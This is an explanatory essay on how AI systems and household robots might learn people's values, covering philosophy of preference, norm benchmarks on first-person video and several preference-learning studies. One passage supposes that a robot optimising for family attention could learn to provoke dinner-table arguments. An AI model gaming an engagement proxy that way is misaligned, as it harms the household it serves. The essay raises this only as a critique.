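Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. He compared three addicts who all take a drug. The first craves it but wishes he would act on some other desire. The second, a willing addict, is glad of the craving. The third, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Similarly, Sen suggested in *Rational Fools* that economists should allow for "metarankings", or rankings of the different preference rankings a person might have.

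Defining values as the desires people want to act on is attractive because a robot can then avoid treating every lapse as a preference while still letting people decide what they value. The definition fits the social media users who limit their own scrolling, and it lets the mother say that she would like a leg but is glad to be someone who gives it away. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a related rule for governments, that they should by default defer to people's own judgements when these are informed and free of behavioural biases.

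It is less clear why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire, as the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975. The mother's wish that she didn't want the leg may exist only because her mother-in-law once called her greedy.

Economists have looked for ways to discount mistaken choices without asking people what they want. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a careful method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe each choice by the available options and the circumstances, such as the time of day or which option is the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances.

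Suppose the mother takes the wings on Sundays and a leg when she is alone at the fridge, and that she could have taken the neck instead both times. The rule implies that legs and wings are both better for her than the neck. It does not rank legs against wings, because she has chosen each over the other.

To get more verdicts, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices where there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which doesn't show that they want to be run over. If the mother gives her son a leg because she wrongly thinks he hates wings, the observer could discard that choice too. But somebody still has to decide whether her family's presence on Sundays distorts her choice or is part of what she is choosing, and going by choices was supposed to avoid this kind of judgement.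 If it distorts her choice, only the leg at the fridge counts. If feeding the others first is part of what she is choosing, the two choices don't conflict.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) are more hopeful that choices can reveal both what people want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it, given some added assumptions. For example, if we assume that a gambler cares about his winnings and not about how a coin lands, then accepting worse odds to bet on tails after five heads in a row shows that he wrongly believes tails has become more likely. That assumption is reasonable in a casino, but at a family dinner, where the question is what the mother cares about, an assumption that strong would already contain most of the answer.

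Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea of removing errors from people's choices to find the preferences underneath. They argue that economists who do this picture each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They see no psychological evidence for this inner chooser. Perfect reasoning can help people get what they want, but it needn't determine what they want. For example, a cafeteria customer might take the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect knowledge, attention and self-control, the customer might still find the cake more tempting at the front, and taking it would not be a reasoning error.

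If this is right, the mother may have no hidden ranking of legs and wings for a program to recover. She wants one when she is with other people and the other when she is at the fridge. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes like Sam's about the wasabi, which was a mistake by anyone's standard. But it suggests that correcting all of a person's mistakes would still leave many of her preferences unsettled.

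Reflection doesn't necessarily settle people's preferences either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers moral puzzles and found that the order and wording of the cases affected their answers about as much as they affected other academics' answers. The effect was no smaller when the philosophers had to wait and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case, or when they were experts on the issues in question. The puzzles were artificial, and people may have had no firm opinions about them, so the results don't show that a parent's view of bedtime stories would be as easy to shift. Preferences that few people have thought hard about, such as whether to eat chicken wings, may be less firm.

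The mother's answer may also depend on who asks. At the table, she will probably tell her mother-in-law that she is happy with the wings. On the phone, she might tell her sister that after fifteen years she would quite like a leg. She might tell the robot whatever would make it stop asking. The complaint to her sister is not necessarily the sincere answer, because people exaggerate their grievances to sympathetic relatives. A robot could word the question in different ways and give more weight to the answers she repeats.

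### When people endorse too little

A stable answer can still be a bad guide to someone's values if she has learned to want only what she can get. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have written about such adaptive preferences. Sen often cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health but only 2.5% of widows did. Widows were badly deprived and very unlikely to have been so much healthier than widowers, so they seem to have expected less.

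The mother who grew up in a house where women ate last may not want a leg at all, and may think it right that she doesn't. She passes Frankfurt's test, because her desires agree with each other. Her preferences are also consistent, and she isn't mistaken about what is on the plate. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment are no more informed or rational than the ones they replaced. Aiming at what people would want if they knew more therefore doesn't solve the problem.

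Overriding her would be worse in most homes, since it would treat a grown woman's upbringing as grounds for not letting her decide what to eat. People also adapt in ways that nobody should want to undo, as when a man of forty stops wishing he were a professional footballer. The mother's case is different because someone else benefited from her wanting less, and she may have suffered for wanting more.

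The robot could test her preference, for instance by offering her a leg for a few weeks when nobody else would have to go without. If she still prefers the wings, there is less reason to doubt her. However, the offer might change what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this worry about AI systems in general, and note that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate influence from manipulation. Serving her the wings every week also influences her, since it helps keep the old habit going.

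### Looking for reasons and norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of this difficulty comes from treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often on the spot. Preferring an option means only judging it better than another, while values such as honesty, beauty and health also describe what is good about it. Philosophers call such value concepts "thick" and concepts like "better" thin, a distinction related to the one anthropologists make between thick and thin descriptions.

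In their model, a person first evaluates the options separately under each concept that matters to her, then weighs these evaluations against one another, if she can, and then acts. The mother might judge that giving away the leg is generous, a little unfair to herself, and respectful to an old woman at the table. On an ordinary Sunday, generosity and respect outweigh the unfairness, so she gives the leg away.

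As with Miriam and her flu vaccine, knowing her reasons helps a robot predict what she would want in other situations. It could work out that she might enjoy half a chicken in a restaurant, where everyone orders their own food, but would give away the last pancake at home.

The model also allows for cases in which people can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither and still not be indifferent, since a small improvement to one of them wouldn't settle the choice. A utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a number, so one option must rank higher or the two must tie. Standard reward functions also score each moment separately, so they can't easily express the value of keeping a promise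 unless the description of the moment includes the earlier promise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow the norms of its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. They think chatbot training already works this way in practice. When companies pay people to compare two answers, the raters mostly judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they would personally enjoy. For a general assistant, the norms would include admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, leaving hard choices to that person, and respecting other people's interests. The assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, but its role would determine how it used them.

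Most alignment research has not taken this approach, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Of those papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. Only 3% described values in the thick sense.

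Some of this is unsurprising, because Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers on alignment, most of them about training AI systems on human preferences, and then looked at later papers that cited them. Pairs of their readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles, 75% of the time on whether it defined values, and only 53% of the time on whether its account was thick or thin, so the finding about preferences is the most secure of the three. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed a larger set of 172 articles and also found that researchers often use the term "value alignment" imprecisely.

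Researchers can develop a good method for learning preferences without defining values, but the missing definition matters when they have to decide what counts as success. A program that correctly predicted the mother's next fifty plates would pass a test of predicting choices, but nobody could tell whether it had learned her values without first defining what a value is.

Smart and colleagues recommend that AI researchers learn from anthropology. They cite David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. Serving the chicken may be such a form. Everyone at the table can see who goes without, and this may matter more to the mother than eating any part of the bird.

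The main difficulty with relying on shared norms is that some are bad. "Women eat last" is a shared norm, and a robot that learned its role from this family could end up enforcing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that many norms are oppressive, so they want the people affected to negotiate the standards. But negotiation tends to favour whoever has the stronger position, as it did when the couple divided the housework, and the mother-in-law might well get her way if this family negotiated about the chicken. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) makes a similar point about whole societies, where the quality of the result could depend on what means people have for taking part.

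### What to put on the mother's plate

The three approaches would have the family's robot collect different evidence.

| | Record | Ask | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | What she takes, what else was available, and what she takes when there is plenty | What she believes about the options, such as whether her son eats wings | Her saying that she likes the wings |
| Endorsement | The leg at the fridge, and anything else that suggests a conflict | Whether she stands by the arrangement, in private and more than once | Choices she made by mistake or disowns |
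| Reasons and norms | Who serves whom, what they say, and what happens when someone breaks the custom | Everyone at the table, about why they do it this way and whether it is fair | Small differences in how often she takes each piece |

Footage made for training robots would provide little of this evidence, because even the evidence about choices requires a view of the whole dish and the other people eating, and the evidence about norms requires sound.

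If the robot goes by her choices, it should give her the wings unless there is a leg to spare. If it goes by what she endorses, it might offer her a leg every other week, provided she has said in private that she would like this. A robot that followed the norms of a good assistant might carve the chicken and hand her the dish, because its job does not include deciding who gets what.

The family could also roast two chickens. If she then took a leg, it would be fairly clear that she had been going without one for the others' sake, and she could have one every Sunday from then on. She might also be slightly disappointed to have nothing left to give up.

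## AI systems that have learned from behaviour

Most research that uses recordings of people to train robots has been about physical skills, such as carving a chicken, which a robot needs before it matters how it shares out the meat. This research has gone fairly well, partly because a video of someone carving also shows where the knife went next, so researchers can check a model's prediction against it. The video doesn't show in the same way what the carver thinks is right, so researchers who study norms or values have had to find something else to check against.

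### Movement

Robotics companies want to know whether video of people can replace recordings of robots, which are expensive because somebody usually has to steer the robot through every task. In an early comparison, Deng and Zhou, who assembled the million-hour HumanNet collection, trained one copy of a vision-language model on 1,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 100 hours of robot recordings. They then trained both on the same 34 hours of a robot doing 100 tasks. The copy trained on human video predicted the robot's movements about as well as the other copy, and slightly better on several groups of tasks. But it had ten times as many hours to learn from, so the result mainly suggests that human video could be a cheaper way to get similar performance.

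Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *HumanScale*, using 5,000 hours each of human video and robot data. Software estimated the positions of people's hands in the video and converted them into equivalent robot movements. After further training on 15 robot tasks, the two versions of the model predicted new recordings of those tasks almost equally well, with an error of 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. On 25 unfamiliar tasks, the version first trained on human video did better, with an error of 0.0204 compared with 0.0254. More robot data hardly reduced the error on unfamiliar tasks, while more human video kept reducing it up to 5,000 hours.

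Ma and colleagues think human video did better because it is more varied. It also provided more examples. Both samples were 100 hours long, but the human video contained about 45,000 separate movements and the robot data only about 8,000, because robots move slowly and often stand idle.

The researchers also tested real robots on three tasks, such as sorting fruit and vegetables. With familiar objects, a robot whose model had learned from human video succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 40% for one whose model had not. With unfamiliar objects, the figures were 90% and 0%. The abstract reads as if these gains were over a model trained on robot data, but the weaker model had learned from neither kind of data before its final training. The experiment therefore doesn't show which kind makes robots better at finishing a task.

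*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a movement robots learn from video of people. The researchers kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. The error in predicting where the robot's wrist would go fell by 10% to 20%, depending on the model and the robot. Errors for wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect this is because software can't estimate such small movements accurately enough from video, and because human and robot fingers touch objects differently.

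The success rate in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% with one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% with another. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so either rise alone could be due to chance. The models also learned better from clips that each showed one complete action than from unsplit recordings, which gives companies another reason to split their footage.

### Household habits

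Loading a dishwasher involves preferences as well as movement. There are about 3.6 million ways to put ten items in ten places, and the dishwasher's owner may care about only a few of the differences, such as whether the good knives go in at all.

Robots often learn such preferences from questions that people answer beforehand. Each person sees a description of a situation and several ways of handling it, and says which they think they would prefer. Researchers then combine many people's answers. Newman (2024) argues in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, that answering these questions is a burden and that people may want something different once they are doing the task. Their preferences may also change while the robot is helping. A man who stacks the bowls at the front because he hates bending down to unload them may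 stop caring where they go if the robot unloads them.

Newman instead proposes that the robot learn from what people naturally do during the task. The thesis uses a dataset of people and robots rearranging objects together to show that a robot needs to keep adapting to the person it is helping. Newman then develops methods for adjusting large pretrained models using behaviour observed as people work.

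Behaviour is a good source to rely on here, since loading a dishwasher passes most of the tests that Beshears and colleagues proposed. Many people would also struggle to describe their own system. But a woman may put the plates at the back only because her husband complains when she doesn't, and a robot that learned from her behaviour would then be learning his preference rather than hers.

### Suitable conduct in first-person video

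Many household decisions affect other people more than deciding where to put plates does. Using video from a person's viewpoint, researchers have tested whether vision-language models can judge what that person should do in such situations.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. The researchers looked for scenes in which norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person wearing the camera has to balance helping against staying safe. The model chooses the most suitable action from four possibilities and "none", and then chooses a justification. The best model tested got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers attributed over 70% of the models' mistakes to poor judgement about norms, and fewer than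 a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

Models have improved since then, but a small change to the questions can undo much of the progress. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, 543 of these questions and asked only for the action. It then replaced the fifth option, "none of the above", with other actions.

| Fifth option | Correct answers | Chose the fifth option |
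|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| An action from a different video | 62.6% | 9.8% |
| An action seen in the same video | 32.4% | 51.6% |

An extra wrong answer did little harm unless it described an action the model could see happening in the scene. If a father is rocking a crying toddler while a pan smokes on the stove behind him, a robot should turn off the heat, but a model with this weakness might decide to rock the toddler.

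Jung and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs, choosing situations where copying someone else would clearly be wrong. One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The right answer is to judge the pitch, as an umpire would, and the wrong answers include getting ready to hit the ball, which the batter is already doing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 66.1% of the questions right, while a person who answered 200 of them got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3% of the time when the best action was passive, like watching, but only 50.9% when it was active.

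Jung and colleagues trained five smaller models on existing first-person data, and all five scored lower afterwards. Their average fell from 29.9% to 18.2%, when guessing would get about 30%. Such data usually shows the wearer's hands, and the models may have learned to infer the answer from the hands instead of the viewpoint. Training on questions of the new kind raised one model's score from 29% to 75.2%, so training can fix at least part of the weakness. The tests didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

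It is also unclear how far to trust EgoNormia's official answers. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers often disagreed with them, mostly because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the clippings, but NoRA's annotators thought the person should keep mowing the current strip. Some model responses marked as mistakes may therefore be reasonable.

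In the new test, models don't choose from a list. They have to propose actions themselves and support each one with reasons based on facts visible in the video. Software then compares their proposals with those of human annotators, who spent 30 to 45 minutes on each clip. The score is

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3),

where A measures how well the actions match, F how well the facts match, and S whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to the right actions. Because the three parts are multiplied together, a model that suggests a sensible action for irrelevant reasons gets a low score.

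GPT-5.2 scored highest of the twelve models tested, at 0.385. This doesn't mean it behaved properly 38.5% of the time, because the annotators couldn't list every reasonable action and a model can lose points for a good suggestion they didn't think of. People lost points this way too. When three participants each suggested one action for 30 of the clips, their suggestions matched the annotators' with an average score of 0.257, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.370 for its chosen action across the full set of clips. Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison, and it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 has better manners than people. The participants' low score probably reflects how often sensible people suggest different actions.

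In both tests of norms in video, the answers counted as correct came from people who had watched a few seconds of footage of a stranger, with no input from the stranger. If one of the clips had shown the mother giving away the chicken legs, these viewers might have answered that she should take one herself, and a model could have scored well by agreeing.

### Predicting a person's choices

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a person's preferences by asking that person to choose again. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, did this with 267 American adults. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries with different prizes and odds. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent, run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to make similar choices for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, and the researchers counted how many the agent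 predicted correctly.

| What the agent received | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that the model wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Most of the agent's accuracy came from general patterns in what people choose. The 13 choices added nine percentage points to that baseline, and the instructions added six. The difference between the two is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

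Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they were harder choices or choices designed to expose departures from standard economic theory. The easy choices revealed little about the person because one lottery was obviously better than the other.

The main problem with the instructions seems to be what people left out. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while the descriptions that the model wrote from the same people's choices averaged 1,546 characters and were almost as useful as the choices themselves. A household robot could perhaps combine the two methods by watching for a while, writing down what it has inferred, and asking the person to correct it, though the experiment did not include the correction step.

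Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. When participants had to decide which of the two the agent should use, 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better method, which is not significantly more than half. If a company let customers pick how its robot learns about them, their picks might be little better than random.

However, the experiment measured how well the agent predicted further choices, not whether it did what people endorse. Suppose a woman who regrets how often she gambles writes, "Always take the safe option," and then picks the riskier lottery all 13 times. An agent that had learned from her earlier bets could get a perfect score, while one that followed her instructions would get zero, even though she may afterwards prefer the second. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear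 when their words and choices conflict, for instance because of temptation or a wish to look good, and leave such cases to future research. Temptation probably had little effect on these lottery choices, but it would matter much more when someone is using a phone at home in the evening.

Participants also made some choices that people might not defend. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so under standard theory the preference shouldn't reverse. Participants who made more reversals like this were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. An agent that learns to predict the reversals will also make them on the person's behalf. Some people would be happy with that, but others would be embarrassed and ask the agent to stop.

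Ellis and Huang also gave the agent both kinds of information. When the choices and instructions conflicted, the agent followed the instructions 67% of the time when it ran on Claude and 49% when it ran on GPT-5.4. How much weight an agent gives a person's instructions over their past choices may therefore depend on which company's model it runs on.

### Learning how helpful people are

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tried to teach agents something closer to a moral value. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, 300 Americans, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a simple cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as possible. A second cook, whose onions were much further from the stove, kept calling for help. The player could leave onions on a shared counter for this cook, but doing so took time and lost the player points.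 The participants didn't know that the other cook was a computer program.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would explain each group's play. Both sets of rewards were high for having onions in the player's own pot. The rewards learned from Latino participants were higher for the other cook having an onion, and agents that used them also favoured sharing more in six new kitchen layouts.

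In the last test, which involved money instead of soup, an agent with a good income had to decide at each step whether to give some to a poorer agent. The agent that had learned from Latino players gave more often than the one that had learned from White players. An agent that had only copied the players' movements would have had no basis for making this decision.

The researchers gave the agents a lot of help, though. They decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" in the game corresponded to "the other agent has money" in the new task. They also added a penalty for running out of money, which the agents had not learned from anyone. They didn't ask any Latino or White participants to play the donation game, so nobody knows whether people would have behaved as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this as a future test and say that a mismatch would mean the AI was culturally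 misaligned. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, so there is good reason to doubt that generosity in the cooking game carries over to donating money.

The players' helpfulness also changed within minutes. In the second round they were in the disadvantaged kitchen, and half of them had a partner who shared. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. By the third round, the difference between the Latino and White groups was no longer statistically significant. An agent trained only on the first round would have learned how each group treats a stranger who hasn't done anything for them yet, which is only part of what they think about helping.

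A more basic problem with using group averages in a household robot is that the spread within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 onions per soup) was at least twice the difference between the groups. A robot that assumed from the averages that a Latino family was generous, or that a White family was less so, would be wrong about many families.

### When behaviour and approval differ

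Participants in the cooking game presumably didn't mind what could be learned about them from their play. Social media systems have learned from behaviour on a far larger scale, and people object to some of the results.

Twitter's ranking software predicted which tweets people would react to, for example by liking or replying, and showed them more of those. In a study published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets it selected for each user with the latest tweets from accounts the user followed, and asked users about both. The software's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political tweets it had chosen. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but users might also have seen less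 from people they disagreed with.

People sometimes choose to reply to tweets that infuriate them, and a system that treats every reaction as approval will look for more tweets like those. Similarly, a household robot that measured its success by how much the family responded to it could learn to start political arguments at dinner, because arguments hold everyone's attention.

Companies usually train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and often describe this as aligning the chatbots with humans. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that this could mean matching the answers people prefer to read or matching the answers people write. They show that training a model for the first can make it worse at the second.

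In the simplest case, training on preferences changes how often a model gives each answer, so that

new share ∝ old share × exp(r/β),

where r is how much people like the answer and β controls how far the training can move the model from its starting point. Suppose that parents in an online forum answer a question about bedtime, and 70 out of 100 answers are curt while 30 are patient. If readers rate the patient answers one point higher and β is 1, their weight rises from 30 to 30 × 2.72 = 81.5, against 70 for the curt ones. A model that started out matching the forum would now give patient answers 54% of the time instead of 30%. It would be nicer to talk to, but it would have the wrong idea of how parents on that forum write.

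Yuan and colleagues tested this with two language models and two collections of online answers that people had written and voted on. Some versions of the models learned from every answer equally, and others gave more weight to popular answers. Stronger weighting towards popular answers made the models better at predicting which new answers people would prefer, but worse at predicting what people would write. Giving more weight to unpopular answers or shuffling the weights at random also made the models worse at predicting what people would write. The loss came from counting some answers more than others, whatever the reason, and deduplicating the footage of the man who nearly always eats porridge caused the same kind of loss.

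A household robot needs both kinds of model. To be useful at eight in the evening, it has to predict that the father will pick up his phone and also know what he would approve of. Parents sometimes tell a child to stop talking and go to sleep, even if they don't like doing so. A robot that learned only from what parents do might sometimes say the same, and one that learned only from what they like might not expect any parent to say it.

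Votes and ratings don't show endorsement either. The voters in these collections were judging other people's answers, probably quickly, and the person who wrote a curt answer may still stand by it.

### Checking with the people on film

None of these studies inferred what people endorse from video of their homes and then asked those people whether the inferences were right. Newman's work is the closest in subject because it studies how to learn people's preferences for household tasks from natural behaviour, but where someone likes to keep their bowls is much easier to infer than how they want to treat their children.

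A company that already pays families for footage could run such a test. A program might watch a family for a month and generate 20 statements about what the mother cares about, which she would accept or reject in private. If she accepted 16, the program would seem accurate. But she might also accept 15 of 20 statements generated from footage of the family next door, because most parents share values such as wanting their children to eat vegetables. In that case, the footage of her own family would have added little. Ellis and Huang could tell how much they had learned about each person only because they knew the agent would score 65% without any information. A test of endorsed values would need a similar baseline.

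Many statements wouldn't help to separate what she endorses from what she does. If the footage shows her folding laundry every evening and the program's statement is that she values a tidy cupboard, her agreement could reflect either. Her agreement would be stronger evidence if the statement were that she would rather leave the laundry until Saturday and sit with her son, since a count of what she does would suggest the opposite. The researchers would need many statements like this, including unflattering ones, because she may be too quick to agree with anything that makes her sound like a good mother. They could also ask her again a month later, after someone else had done the laundry for a few weeks.
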